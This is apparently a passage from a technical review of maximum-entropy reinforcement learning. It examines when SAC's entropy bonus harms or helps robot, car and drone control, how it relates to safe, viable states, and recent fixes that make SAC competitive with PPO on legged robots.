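The drone chases a target along a simple path after a small initial disturbance. Its reward is −5 times the distance to the target, minus the sizes of its three tilt and heading angles. Zhang and colleagues also built a simplified version in which the path lines up with one pair of rotors, so they set the other pair's thrust to zero and let the agent choose only the total thrust and the forward tilting force. SAC quickly learned to fly this version, but it always failed when it had to control four independent rotor speeds. PPO succeeded with all four rotor speeds from the same starting conditions.

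The contrast fits the earlier argument about action dimensions, since the realistic drone needs precision in twice as many commands. But it doesn't isolate the effect of entropy, because fixing two rotors also stabilises the drone, which makes good actions easier to find and their values easier to estimate.

The four-legged robot is a simulation of an open-source design from the company Petoi, and it has to walk steadily despite disturbances. The paper's main text describes the robot's eight actions as joint angles, but the appendix describes them as joint torques.

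Each algorithm ran with five random seeds per task. SAC used a fixed temperature of α = 0.2, and PPO used no entropy bonus. Both had a discount factor of 0.99 and networks with two hidden layers of 256 units, but other settings differed, such as the learning rate on the vehicle (0.001 for SAC and 0.0003 for PPO). Unlike PPO, SAC also reuses old data, so the gap between them could have several causes. DDPG is a useful control because it is off-policy like SAC but has a deterministic policy and no entropy bonus. Zhang and colleagues plotted its results on all six tasks but did not discuss them.

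### Soft and plain values at a critical moment

To isolate the effect of entropy, they trained plain critics alongside SAC's soft ones on the same data, as in the six-state example. Only the soft critics guided the policy, so the plain ones did not affect what SAC learned. The researchers could then plot both sets of values across the action range for a chosen state and compare them.

For the vehicle, Zhang and colleagues chose a moment when the car was about to leave the track. The soft Q-values were high across a broad region of steering and throttle commands. SAC's mean action lay in the middle of that region and steered the car left and forward, further off course. The plain Q-values were high only in a small region, where the car brakes and steers back towards the track, and PPO had learned an action there. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to the policy's high entropy in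 the states further off the track.

The drone has four commands, too many to plot at once, so the plot covers only the two rotors aligned with the direction of flight. SAC's mean action gave too little thrust to hold the drone up. Other actions had the highest values without the entropy bonus. PPO's action gave more thrust to the rear motor and flew the drone towards its path.

These maps are the most direct evidence that entropy changed SAC's choices. The plain critics found a better region using SAC's own data. PPO, which learned from separate data, chose actions similar to those in that region.

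The plain values describe SAC's policy, not the best possible one. If SAC would not follow through on a good recovery, the first step of that recovery gets a low plain value too, just as the good route did at the start of training in the six-state example. The peak of a plain map is therefore the best next action for an agent that will keep behaving like SAC, but the best action for a skilled driver may be different.

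The maps also cover only one state per task, which Zhang and colleagues picked to illustrate the problem. They don't report how often the soft and plain rankings disagree along a whole trajectory. The drone's map varies only two rotors, so it might miss better actions that require changing the other two.

The evidence is weakest for the four-legged robot. In a summary for general readers, Zhang and colleagues list guiding such a robot as a task where the bonus can backfire. In their experiments, SAC learned this task less well than PPO, but they report no value map for it and no test of removing the entropy reward.

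### Switching to plain values

They ran that test on the vehicle and the quadrotor with a modified algorithm, SAC-AdaEnt. It trains both sets of critics and decides separately for each state in a training batch which set to use:

1. Sample several actions from the current policy.
2. Estimate the soft and plain Q-values of each action, which gives two lists of numbers.
3. Compute the cosine similarity of the two lists.
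4. If the similarity is above a threshold, update the policy in that state with the soft values. Otherwise, use the plain values.

The algorithm always keeps the actor entropy term, so when it switches to plain values, its policy update is the same as SACLite's. Automatic temperature tuning, by contrast, changes α in every state at once.

If the entropy reward causes SAC's failures, performance should improve when the algorithm can drop it. Zhang and colleagues also made the same change to soft Q-learning, to check that the result did not depend on the details of SAC. The table gives average returns and standard deviations, and higher numbers are better:

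| Algorithm | Vehicle | Quadrotor | Hopper |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC, α = 0.2 | −2004 ± 868 | −475 ± 245 | 3484 ± 324 |
| SAC, tuned α | −1552 ± 637 | −667 ± 233 | 2572 ± 901 |
| SAC-AdaEnt | −1250 ± 725 | −248 ± 45 | 3285 ± 958 |
| Soft Q-learning | −2715 ± 453 | −6083 ± 1632 | 2998 ± 158 |
| Soft Q-learning with AdaEnt | −2078 ± 267 | −4499 ± 864 | 3116 ± 25 |

AdaEnt improved both algorithms on the two tasks where SAC had struggled. With SAC-AdaEnt, the car braked and steered back to the track at the critical moment, and the drone produced enough lift to follow the path. AdaEnt leaves the rest of the algorithm unchanged, so these results are better evidence about the cause than the comparison with PPO.

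On the vehicle, though, the results overlap heavily. If the standard deviations describe five independent runs, SAC-AdaEnt leads ordinary SAC by about 1.5 standard errors, which could easily be chance. It leads SAC with a tuned temperature by only 302, less than half of either standard deviation. The quadrotor result is more convincing because SAC-AdaEnt leads ordinary SAC by about 2 standard errors and tuned SAC by nearly 4, and the runs were much more consistent.

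The soft Q-learning results add some support, particularly on the vehicle, where the improvement with AdaEnt is about 2.7 standard errors. On the quadrotor, soft Q-learning with AdaEnt still scored −4499, far below ordinary SAC's −475, so most of its poor performance there must have another cause, or one that AdaEnt doesn't fix.

In their slides, Zhang and colleagues say AdaEnt outperforms MaxEnt methods on tasks where those methods fail. The table doesn't include PPO, so we can't tell from it how much of the gap with PPO AdaEnt closed. In the paper, they present AdaEnt as a test of the explanation rather than a practical algorithm, because comparing the two maps properly requires estimating values across the whole action range, which is unrealistic with many commands.

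### What the similarity test detects

AdaEnt is meant to switch in the states where entropy misleads the policy, but cosine similarity is a poor way to find them. It treats the two lists of values as arrows and compares their directions, giving 1 when they point the same way and −1 when they point in opposite directions. When all the values in a state share a large offset, the offset largely determines the arrows' directions, and the differences between actions barely affect the similarity.

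Three made-up cases with two actions each show what can go wrong:

| Plain Q-values | Soft Q-values | Same ranking? | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| −101, −100 | −90, −91 | No | 0.9999 |
| −1, 1 | 19, 21 | Yes | 0.05 |
| −6, −5 | 14, 15 | Yes | −0.99 |

In the top row, entropy reverses the ranking of the actions, but the similarity is almost perfect, so the algorithm would probably keep the soft values. In the other two rows, entropy adds 20 to the value of both actions without changing their order, yet the algorithm would probably switch away from the soft values.

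Offsets of this size are plausible here. The vehicle and quadrotor tasks give only penalties as rewards, so their plain values are negative, and far below zero when the agent performs badly. At α = 0.2, a nearly uniform policy over two commands between −1 and 1 can raise a soft Q-value by as much as 27. Where future penalties are small, that is enough to make the soft values positive and the similarity close to −1, regardless of how the actions are ranked.

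SAC's own policy update is unaffected by such offsets. Kleuker, Ponse and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Critic Estimation in Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms*, point out that the update depends only on the differences in value between actions, which can be small compared with the values themselves. They tested whether SAC would learn better from critics trained directly on those differences, using random hyperparameter settings on fourteen tasks, and found no improvement. The offset therefore did not seem to be limiting SAC's critics, but sensitivity to it is still a serious flaw in a test for misranking. Subtracting each list's average before computing the similarity would fix all three cases, giving −1 in the top row and 1 in the others.

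AdaEnt's better scores are therefore reasonable evidence that the entropy reward hurt SAC on these tasks, especially on the quadrotor. They are weaker evidence that the harm came from reversed action rankings in critical states. AdaEnt may also have switched to plain values in many harmless states. In that case it was mostly acting as SACLite, and its gains could partly come from steadier value estimates. Running SACLite on the same tasks would have shown whether the choice of states mattered.

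### How large is the bonus next to the rewards?

The reward formulas allow a rough check on whether a reversal could explain SAC's losses. Suppose that staying on the track required both of the car's commands to stay within a hundredth of their range at every step. Compared with acting uniformly, the policy would give up

0.2 × 2 × ln 100 = 1.84

of entropy bonus per step. The track penalty reaches 1.84 when the car is only 0.3 units outside the circle. An exact MaxEnt-optimal policy would therefore have little reason to stay much further out than that, unless the car needed far more precision.

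SAC-AdaEnt's average return on the vehicle was 753 higher than SAC's. At 1.84 per step, SAC would need about 410 steps to lose that much. If the episodes were shorter, a reversal at the optimum could not explain the whole gap at this level of precision, and some of SAC's loss would have to come from imperfect learning. Entropy may still have contributed to that imperfect learning. If SAC's policy would leave the track after either of two actions, their plain values may be close, and a modest difference in entropy can then determine which one it prefers.

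A reversal could more easily explain the quadrotor results. The same precision in four commands lowers the entropy bonus by 3.68 per step, as much as the penalty for being 0.74 units from the target. SAC-AdaEnt's lead of 228 equals the bonus lost over only about 62 steps.

SAC can learn to command four rotors directly in other circumstances. In *Dynamic Entropy Tuning in Reinforcement Learning Low-Level Quadcopter Control*, Mahran, Gamal and El-Badawy (2025) trained it to fly a simulated Crazyflie, a palm-sized drone, from a random starting point to a fixed position and hover there. After four million steps with automatic tuning, the drone settled at the target without a lasting error, even from some starting points outside the region used in training.

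Their reward may help explain the different outcome, because it rises steeply close to the target. By their formula, a drone receives about 19.9 per step at one centimetre from the target and about 6.9 at ten centimetres, a difference of 13. In Zhang and colleagues' task, the same improvement adds 0.45 per step if distances are in metres. Holding four commands within a tenth of their range reduces the entropy bonus by 1.84 at α = 0.2, so at that temperature the reward gained from extra accuracy could exceed the lost bonus in the first task but not in the second.

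The comparison is only suggestive. Hovering is a different task from following a moving target, and in Mahran and colleagues' experiments the tuned temperature rose during training instead of staying at 0.2. They also found that SAC earned much less reward with a fixed temperature when the drone could start further away, whereas in Zhang and colleagues' experiments tuning lowered the average quadrotor score. Mahran and colleagues show only one training curve for each setting and don't report how results varied between seeds, so their results can't establish whether a fixed or tuned temperature is better for drones.

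### Where the bonus helps

On the other three tasks, PPO without an entropy bonus tended to settle on a poor solution. In the wall task, for example, the agent starts at (0, 0) and must reach (3, 0), but a wall at x = 2 runs from y = −2 to y = 2. One move is long enough to clear the end of the wall, and the agent earns a reward for any progress towards the goal.

At first, that reward favors the wrong direction. Moving straight ahead and stopping just short of the wall earns almost 2 for progress, while moving to either end of the wall earns only about 0.76. Moving too far ahead incurs a penalty of 200. The agent has to accept less immediate progress to get the 500 points for reaching the goal.

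PPO updates its policy using the *advantage*, which measures how much better an action is than the policy's average. Zhang and colleagues found positive advantages in front of the wall and near its ends. PPO's mean action moved to the middle of the region in front of the wall and stayed there because the surrounding actions had negative advantages. Its standard deviation then shrank, which made PPO even less likely to sample the moves around the wall. SAC's policy went around the wall and earned an average return of 502 ± 0.6.

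Something similar happened on Acrobot, where a motor at the elbow has to swing a two-link arm upright and balance it. Both algorithms learned to swing the arm up. Near the top, SAC applied a torque that cancelled the arm's momentum, but PPO's policy had narrowed too early and the arm kept falling back.

At one point in training on Hopper, SAC's soft values were higher for leaning forward, while its plain values were higher for steadier poses, such as bending the knee and jumping up. Leaning forward was risky, but Zhang and colleagues report that it made higher rewards possible later. A disagreement between soft and plain values is therefore not by itself a sign of harm. The plain values of a half-trained policy can undervalue an action that will lead to more reward once the agent learns what to do next.

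Zhang and colleagues think PPO benefits in the other three tasks from changing its policy in small steps, which makes it less likely to abandon a narrow range of good actions once it has found one. The small steps also keep it from getting past the wall.

The comparisons with PPO don't show which part of SAC helped. The actor entropy term might have been enough, since a wider policy would sample more moves around the wall even if the value estimates left out entropy. SAC-AdaEnt, which keeps that term, did about as well as SAC on the wall task, with a return of 501.5 compared with SAC's 502.0. On Acrobot it averaged −36 ± 16, compared with −45 ± 8 for SAC. On Hopper its average was slightly lower than SAC's and its spread was three times as large, so the entropy reward may have made learning more reliable there.

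## Does a preference for many available actions make control safer?

A preference for states where many actions work can also keep a machine out of danger. Massiani and colleagues found this effect in a grid world and two simulated control tasks, and they advise against lowering the temperature towards zero when robustness matters. Zhang and colleagues blame the same preference for the failures of their simulated car and drone. Whether the preference helps or harms depends largely on how much entropy an agent can still collect after it has failed.

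### Viable states

The designer first chooses a set of failure states, such as every position in which a car is off the road. Failure is already unavoidable from some states outside this set, such as when a car is still on the road but going too fast for the bend. The states from which some policy can avoid failure forever make up the *viability kernel*, and a viable action keeps the agent inside it. Massiani and colleagues call a policy safe if it never leads to failure from any state in the kernel.

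If random disturbances can be arbitrarily large, no policy is guaranteed to avoid failure forever. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines a state as viable if some policy has a high probability of avoiding failure for a fixed number of steps.

The number of viable actions limits a safe policy's entropy, so the agent receives little entropy bonus next to a failure state, where few actions are viable. This also lowers the value of states from which many actions lead towards failure, though the effect fades with distance. The MaxEnt-optimal safe policy therefore tends to stay away from failure states.

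Counting the viable actions in each visited state would work less well than using entropy. An agent could score highly in a state where nearly all the viable actions lead to trouble, as long as it always took the one that didn't. With entropy, the agent gets credit only for actions it sometimes takes.

### The fenced cliff

The simplest example from Massiani and colleagues is a grid in which the agent starts in the bottom-left corner and must reach the right-hand column. Three cells in the middle of the bottom row are a cliff. The agent can normally move in four directions, and it receives a reward of −1 for each step outside the target column. A fence removes any action that would enter the cliff, so the agent has three actions instead of four in the cells beside it.

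The maximum entropy is ln 4 = 1.39 in the open and ln 3 = 1.10 beside the fence. At α = 4, one of the temperatures plotted, the difference is worth 1.15 per step, slightly more than the penalty for an extra step. As the temperature rises, the most likely path moves further from the cliff and takes longer to reach the target. An agent that maximises entropy alone heads for the top corners. From the left side of the grid, it prefers the top-left corner to the target.

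The agent cannot fall in this version, so its detour away from the fence does not make it safer and results from the entropy reward alone.

Massiani and colleagues also prove that a higher temperature never lowers the discounted entropy of the optimal safe policy, and they use this entropy as their measure of robustness. The proof does not show that such a policy copes better with disturbances, a question they leave to experiments.

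### From a fence to a penalty

A learning agent usually doesn't know which actions are viable, so the designer has to replace the constraint that rules out unviable actions with a penalty p for failing. Without an entropy bonus, a large enough penalty can reproduce the constrained solution exactly. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026) describes the same property for convex control problems, where the controller violates a heavily penalised constraint only if it has no way to satisfy it.

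With an entropy bonus, no finite penalty can rule out unviable actions completely, because the Boltzmann policy gives every action some probability. Massiani and colleagues prove a weaker result for finite problems with deterministic transitions. For any small positive number δ, a large enough penalty pushes the probability of every unviable action below δ in every viable state. The probabilities of the viable actions approach those in the problem where unviable actions are forbidden. Once δ is small enough, the most likely action in each viable state is itself viable, so an agent that starts in a viable state and always takes the most likely action stays safe.

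Their proof gives a sufficient penalty for reaching a chosen δ:

p > ( u₁ − v₁ + α(u₂ − ln δ) ) / u₃

Here u₁ is an upper limit on the return after an unviable action, before the penalty, and v₁ is a lower limit on the value of a viable action. The later entropy is at most u₂, and u₃ is the smallest fraction of the penalty that counts against an unviable action after discounting. The required penalty grows linearly with the temperature.

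A second version of the cliff removes the fence. An agent that falls receives a penalty of p once and then stays in the cliff forever, where it no longer receives the penalty of 1 per step and can still choose among four actions that have no effect. In this version, raising the penalty p made the policy safer, and raising the temperature made it less safe. A high enough temperature outweighed any fixed value of p.

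### Tests with noisy actions

Massiani and colleagues then trained SAC on two simulated tasks at ten fixed temperatures, with 25 runs at each. In one task, the agent starts with a pendulum upright and fails if the pendulum tilts by 90 degrees. The reward is highest at a tilt of 40 degrees, where the motor is too weak to hold the pendulum, so seeking reward takes the agent towards the edge of the viability kernel. The other task is Hopper, with an added penalty for falling. The penalty for failure is 90 on the pendulum. On Hopper it is 500 according to the paper's main text and 300 according to its list of settings.

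After training, they used the most likely action in each state, added uniform random noise to it, and counted the episodes without a failure. The agents had trained without this added noise. The table shows average success rates over 100 episodes per run:

| Task and noise | α = 0.1 | α = 0.2 | α = 0.5 | α = 0.8 | α = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, ±1.0 | 16% | 96% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
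| Pendulum, ±1.6 | 0% | 20% | 92% | 98% | 92% |
| Pendulum, ±2.0 | 0% | 0% | 42% | 63% | 61% |
| Hopper, none | 93% | 92% | 100% | 100% | 89% |
| Hopper, ±0.5 | 31% | 35% | 54% | 92% | 83% |
| Hopper, ±1.0 | 0% | 1% | 14% | 42% | 48% |

The pendulum's torque ranges from −2 to 2 and each Hopper command from −1 to 1, so the strongest noise is as large as the largest command. The pendulum results are convincing because the agent visibly holds the pendulum closer to upright at higher temperatures. Hopper shows the same trend, but its results vary much more between runs, with a standard deviation of 29 percentage points at α = 1 without noise.

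This robustness comes with lower return. On Hopper, the robot hops more slowly as the temperature rises, and in some runs it learns to stand still and collect the reward for staying upright. Massiani and colleagues describe standing still as arguably the most robust behaviour, but the robot is then no longer doing its task.

These tests don't isolate the effect of the entropy reward as the fenced cliff does. An agent that trains with random actions experiences the results of its mistakes, so even its plain Q-values are lower near a danger. Massiani and colleagues mention a textbook cliff problem in which an agent learns a safer path for this reason, without an entropy bonus. They did not test SAC with an entropy term only in the actor, which might have produced some of the same robustness.

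Failure also ends the episode in these tests, and the lost entropy bonus acts as an extra penalty that grows with the temperature. On the pendulum, a uniform policy has an entropy of ln 4 = 1.39. At α = 1 and γ = 0.99, losing that bonus forever would lower the discounted return by 139, more than the stated penalty of 90. The trained policies are less random and so lose less, but agents at high temperatures still face a larger effective penalty.

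### Robust return is a different guarantee

Eysenbach and Levine (2021), in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, prove a result about return. They imagine an adversary that sees the policy and then changes the transition probabilities to make it perform as badly as possible. The adversary has a limited budget ε, which it can spend on large changes in a few states or small changes in many. For an episode of T steps, the worst expected return satisfies

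worst-case return ≥ T exp( J̄(π) − ε )

where J̄ is the MaxEnt objective at α = 1, computed with a modified reward. The modified reward is (1/T) ln r plus the entropy of the next state, where r is the reward the designer cares about.

The theorem as printed is wrong because it omits the −ε. For a single step with one state and two actions that both earn 1, the printed bound is 2, but the return is always 1. Jensen's inequality gives the corrected version above, which yields exactly 1 in this case.

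The theorem requires positive rewards and transitions with finite entropy. The modified reward may also be hard to compute unless the dynamics are equally random everywhere. Eysenbach and Levine acknowledge that an agent trained on the original reward r does not get this guarantee for r. They add that their set of disturbances differs from the sets normally used in robust control, and that MaxEnt policies may not be robust to the disturbances in those sets.

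For finite action sets, they show that the budget ε is at least as large as the policy's total entropy over the episode. A higher temperature therefore protects against a larger set of disturbances. But in the corrected bound, ε cancels the policy's entropy in J̄, so the extra entropy does not raise the guaranteed return.

An earlier paper, *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?* (2019), gives a related result for uncertain rewards. For any set of possible reward functions, there is a reward function whose MaxEnt-optimal policy has the best worst-case return over the set. The proof builds this reward from the log probabilities of a policy that already solves the robust problem, so the designer would have to solve that problem before choosing the reward.

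A guarantee on expected return also does not rule out failure. The car in the earlier example earns 100 if it stays on the road and 45 if it slides off. If it slides off in one run out of ten, its expected return is still 94.5, so a lower bound of 90 would hold despite a failure rate that no operator would accept. Massiani and colleagues draw the same distinction, since they want a policy to keep satisfying its safety constraints under disturbances.

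In Eysenbach and Levine's experiments, robustness often came from having several ways to do a task. They trained a simulated robot arm to insert a peg into a hole, then searched for the worst way to move the hole. Both SAC and a standard method succeeded almost every time after small shifts. When the hole moved by 1.5 or 2 centimetres, only SAC still succeeded, and neither method coped with larger shifts. SAC used many paths to the hole, while the standard method always took the same one.

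In a pushing task, the same variety often let SAC's policy get a puck past an obstacle that was absent in training, while the standard policy almost always hit the obstacle. This robustness depends on sampling different routes, some of which still work after the obstacle is added. It is useful when a robot can retry, but less useful when the first collision already causes harm.

In a navigation task, SAC's policy had low entropy while passing penalized regions and higher entropy once it was clear of them, and it often found a way around a new obstacle. Adding constant noise to the standard policy could also get the agent past the obstacle, but the agent then strayed into the penalized regions. However, when the researchers displaced a puck mid-episode, only the policy with the largest entropy coefficient coped with the larger displacements.

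### What the agent can do after failing

Many actions are equally good far from a cliff, where none of them leads to a fall, but all actions are also equally good at the bottom, where they no longer affect the outcome. The entropy term does not distinguish between these situations, so only the rewards and the rules for what happens after a failure can.

*Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space* (Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues, 2022) describes agents that have no task reward and maximise only the entropy of their future actions and states. One agent moves through four rooms and must eat to keep its energy above zero. It wanders widely when it has plenty of energy, but heads for food with almost no randomness when its energy is low. A dead agent has only one action left, so its entropy stays at zero, which the researchers say gives their framework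 an implicit survival instinct.

In *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization*, Kiefer (2025) argues that these agents' apparently goal-directed behaviour depends on that instinct, which is implicit in how the model divides the world into actions and states. If a dead agent could still choose among nine moves that did nothing, it would receive the full action entropy, so a living agent would have no reason to look for food.

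If the earlier agent, with two viable actions out of 20, can choose freely among all 20 forever after a failure, then failing increases its entropy bonus. At α = 0.2 and γ = 0.99, having ten times as many equivalent actions adds 0.2 × ln 10 = 0.46 per step, or about 46 in total. The penalty for failing plus any task reward the agent loses must outweigh this gain. A car that earns 1 per step on the road and nothing after failing loses 100, so no penalty is needed. If it earns 0.3 per step, it loses only 30, and the designer must add a penalty of at least 16.

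Ending the episode at failure changes the calculation, but how much it helps depends on the type of action:

| Viable actions | After failure | Entropy bonus if the agent stays safe | Entropy bonus if it fails | Loss needed to balance them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 20 | All 20 remain available | 14 | 60 | 46 |
| 2 of 20 | Episode ends | 14 | 0 | None |
| A tenth of the range from −1 to 1 | Full range remains available | −32 | 14 | 46 |
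| A tenth of the range from −1 to 1 | Episode ends | −32 | 0 | 32 |

With a finite set of actions, entropy is never negative, so ending the episode is always an extra penalty. In continuous control, it is a penalty only while the safe policy's discounted entropy is positive. Otherwise, the entropy bonus can favor failing, as it did for the balancing robot.

A delay before the failure increases the required penalty. A car that takes the wrong line may immediately lose any chance of recovering, yet slide off only 60 steps later. At γ = 0.99, discounting over those 60 steps reduces the penalty to 55 per cent of its size, so the designer would need a penalty of about 84 instead of 46. Reducing γ to 0.95 lowers the entropy advantage to 9, but it also shrinks the penalty to less than 5 per cent, so the designer would need about 200. Massiani and colleagues note that the required penalty can grow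 exponentially with this delay. They suggest penalising hopeless states earlier, which requires a way to recognise them.

### Sampled and most likely actions

The example with 20 actions also shows how sensitive a sampled policy is to the penalty. Assume that both viable actions return the agent to the same state, that the other 18 cause failure, and that there are no other rewards. Solving the soft Bellman equation exactly gives the following failure rates:

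| Penalty | Chance of failure per step | Average number of steps before failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 1.1 |
| 32.3 | 50% | 2 |
| 44.4 | 10% | 10 |
| 46.8 | 1% | 100 |
| 47.4 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 48.8 | 0.0001% | 1,000,000 |

Above a penalty of about 46, each additional 0.46 divides the risk by roughly ten. The risk never reaches zero, and it accumulates over many steps. Even at one failure per million steps, a robot that issues 50 commands per second would fail about every five and a half hours.

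The policy is just as sensitive to the temperature, α. With the penalty fixed at 48.8, raising α from 0.2 to 0.25 increases the chance of failure per step from one in a million to about 30 per cent. Automatic tuning can raise α this much during training without changing the penalty. A much larger penalty provides a safety margin, but Massiani and colleagues warn that very large penalties can make neural-network value estimates unstable.

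The proof isn't much help in choosing the penalty. For this example, its entropy term alone gives a penalty of about 1,200. The proof bounds the entropy at each step by 20 ln 20, but ln 20 would be enough, and using that instead lowers the figure to about 60.

An agent that always takes the most likely action avoids the sampling risk. In this example, each viable action is more likely than any unviable one at every positive penalty, so the agent never fails, even where sampling from the policy would lead to failure within a few steps.

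But choosing the most likely action helps only if the soft Q-values rank the actions correctly. Suppose that, one step earlier, the agent can choose a milder failure that has a penalty of 40 and leaves all 20 actions available, while a failure in the later state has a penalty of 60. Continuing to the later state has a soft Q-value of 13.7, and the milder failure has 19.3. An agent that always takes the most likely action will therefore fail every time. Raising the milder penalty above about 46 would correct the ranking.

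The theorem does not cover the mean action that SAC users normally take in continuous control, which can fall between two safe options. It also does not cover a route that is safe but earns little reward. If the bad route in the six-state example counts as a low-reward outcome instead of a failure, no failure penalty changes its value.

In some situations, no safe state leaves the agent many available actions. The pendulum can stay upright and the hopping robot can stand still, so in both tests the agent could gain room for error by giving up some reward. But a car that has entered a bend too fast may have only a narrow range of steering commands that keeps it on the road, and the only states with more available actions may be off the road. A preference for many available actions may have helped earlier, if it made the car slow down before the bend.

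Designers can also handle safety separately from the reward. Eisele and colleagues train a filter that replaces an unviable action with the nearest viable one. On a cart with a pole and a simulated walker, this reduced failures during training by two orders of magnitude compared with established safe-learning methods. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (Ju, Peters and Arenz, 2026) combines PPO with a critic that predicts whether a four-legged robot is about to fail and a filter that changes the robot's action as little as possible. In simulation, this combination reduced catastrophic failures under action noise, external disturbances and changes in terrain, while returns stayed competitive.

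An accurate filter can block an unviable action whether it came from sampling or from a wrong ranking. But the filter depends on a learned estimate of which actions are viable, and it doesn't change viable actions, so an agent that prefers to stand still will keep doing so.

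## Is entropy the reason SAC falls behind on robot control?

Engineers mostly train walking robots with PPO because SAC has often learned more slowly or failed outright in their simulators. The car and drone failures in Zhang and colleagues' experiments suggest that the entropy bonus might be the cause. Since 2025, however, several groups have made SAC match or outperform PPO while keeping the entropy reward, so entropy is not a general obstacle to controlling robots. These successes are weaker evidence against the narrower claim that the bonus can reverse the ranking of actions in a critical state, because most of them used a small bonus or tasks in which a robot can usually correct an error at the next step.

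### Three faults in the training set-up

IsaacLab, a simulator from NVIDIA, runs thousands of copies of a robot at once. In *Bridging the Gap*, Sabatini, Li and Hutter (2026) attribute SAC's poor results there to badly scaled exploration, mishandled time limits and slow learning from delayed rewards. On the paper's project page, they call these problems "a handful of fixable bugs, not a deep algorithmic mismatch".

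The exploration problem comes from the action range. SAC samples joint commands from a squashed bell curve, scaled to the range the simulator declares. In some tasks that range is far wider than a trained robot uses, so SAC begins by pushing the joints towards their limits. Sabatini and colleagues calculated the range from each joint's limits. They also started the policy close to the robot's default pose, with a standard deviation of 0.15 before squashing.

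Raffin (2025), in *Getting SAC to Work on a Massive Parallel Simulator*, had already identified the mismatch in action ranges. Shukla (2025), in *Speeding Up SAC with Massively Parallel Simulation*, found that a fairly standard SAC could match or beat the training speed of tuned PPO on four manipulation tasks in ManiSkill. That simulator supports normalised action ranges, so the result is consistent with the mismatch explanation.

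Time limits cause trouble when the training code treats them as failures. Under the reward formula for the four-legged robot ANYmal, following the commanded velocity perfectly earns 1.5 per step before penalties, so at γ = 0.97 the robot's discounted future reward is about 50. If the code treats the time limit as a fall, the critics learn to estimate that future reward as zero, even though the state looks like any other. Sabatini and colleagues store the last state before the simulator resets the robot, so the critics can re-estimate its value at each update.

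Delayed rewards matter on rough ground, where one bad step can end an episode. An ordinary critic target covers only one step, so it takes many updates for a fall to affect the values of earlier actions. Sabatini and colleagues used five-step targets, which add up five rewards before adding the critics' estimate.

With these changes, SAC matched PPO on five four-legged robots and beat it on two humanoids, using reward functions designed for PPO. SAC still took longer to train, and its results varied more between seeds.

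The critics' targets kept the entropy reward, but the fixes change its influence. The entropy advantage of an imprecise route grows with the logarithm of the full action range. If the declared range is 100 times too wide, acting uniformly over it earns an extra 4.6α per joint at each step. For twelve joints, this is 11 per step at α = 0.2, but only 0.06 at α = 0.001, the starting temperature in this study. Correcting the range also removes this possible cause of misranking.

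Five-step targets also weaken the entropy reward. As printed, the formula sums only task rewards over the five steps and includes entropy only in the value estimate at the end. For a policy with constant entropy and γ = 0.97, the critics' values include about 6 steps' worth of later entropy, compared with 32 for one-step targets. Sabatini and colleagues compare the complete method with PPO, so their results don't separate the effect of faster learning from that of a weaker entropy reward.

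### FastTD3 and two versions of FastSAC

TD3 learns from stored data, as SAC does, but has a deterministic policy and no entropy bonus. *FastTD3* (Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues, 2025) adapted it to parallel simulation, with batches of 32,768 transitions and critics that predict a distribution of returns instead of an average. FastTD3 solved a range of humanoid tasks in under three hours on one graphics processor. Leading algorithms had failed to solve many tasks from the same benchmark in 48 hours.

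The researchers then applied the recipe to SAC to make FastSAC, which learned much faster than ordinary SAC but more slowly than FastTD3, and tended to be unstable in training. They suggested that maximising entropy is difficult with many action dimensions. This fits the earlier calculation, in which precision reduces entropy further with each additional command that must be precise. But they offered this as a hypothesis, and in their main text they don't test it or report FastSAC's target entropy.

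Many of the same researchers later got FastSAC to work in *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes* (Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues, 2025). They trained two humanoids, the Unitree G1 and the Booster T1, to walk on rough ground while being pushed in simulation. Training took 15 minutes on one graphics processor. FastSAC learned faster than PPO and slightly outperformed FastTD3 in several walking set-ups. It also took less time than FastTD3 to learn a dance lasting more than two minutes, which a real G1 then performed.

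Their algorithm keeps the entropy reward in the critics' targets, so maximising entropy over many joints did not make the earlier instability unavoidable. They added layer normalisation, which keeps signals inside the network at a steady scale, and averaged the two critics' estimates instead of taking the lower one.

Seo and colleagues also restrained SAC's exploration. A widely used version allows a standard deviation of up to e², or 7.4, before squashing, which puts about four in five commands more than 96 per cent of the way to a limit. They found that this, combined with a high starting temperature (α), sometimes made training unstable, so they lowered the maximum standard deviation to 1 and started α at 0.001. Too much randomness was therefore part of the problem, but the evidence suggests that the trouble lay in the early policy rather than in a preference for randomness that remains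 at the optimum. Tuning α automatically consistently outperformed the fixed temperatures they tried.

### Errors in the critics

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *FlashSAC*, attribute SAC's difficulty with robot control mainly to its critics. A critic's target includes its own estimate for the next state, so errors can compound. The risk is greatest for combinations of state and action that the stored data barely cover, and robots with many joints have many such combinations. FlashSAC limits the size of the network's weights, internal signals and gradients to stop these errors from growing. It also uses larger networks and makes only two updates for every 1,024 new transitions.

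FlashSAC slightly outperformed PPO on simpler robots, such as four-legged walkers and arms with grippers. Its lead was much larger on humanoids and robot hands, even though PPO trained on four times as many steps. A real G1 humanoid climbed stairs after about 4 hours of training in simulation with FlashSAC, compared with nearly 20 hours with PPO.

To test their explanation, Kim and colleagues started from a plain critic network and added the stabilising components one at a time. Training became steadier and scores improved. FlashSAC builds on the standard SAC target, and none of these components removes entropy from it. One does rescale the rewards, which changes their size relative to the temperature until automatic tuning compensates.

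Similar failures occur without an entropy reward. In Kim and colleagues' tests, FastTD3 often failed or did poorly on tasks such as making a four-legged robot walk or pulling a cube with a robot arm. Ball and colleagues trained RLPD, their version of SAC, on three robot-hand tasks with only 22 human demonstrations and no entropy term in the critics' targets. RLPD beat earlier methods when it used layer normalisation, but made no progress on any of the three tasks without it.

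Entropy can also be a poor way to explore. Independent random commands tend to cancel out when a robot has many joints, so the robot jitters instead of trying something new. FlashSAC sometimes repeats the same random disturbance for several steps, and Kim and colleagues found that it learned more slowly and scored lower without this repetition. Poor exploration can therefore keep an agent from finding a good manoeuvre, even if its value estimates would rank the manoeuvre correctly.

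### How random were the successful policies?

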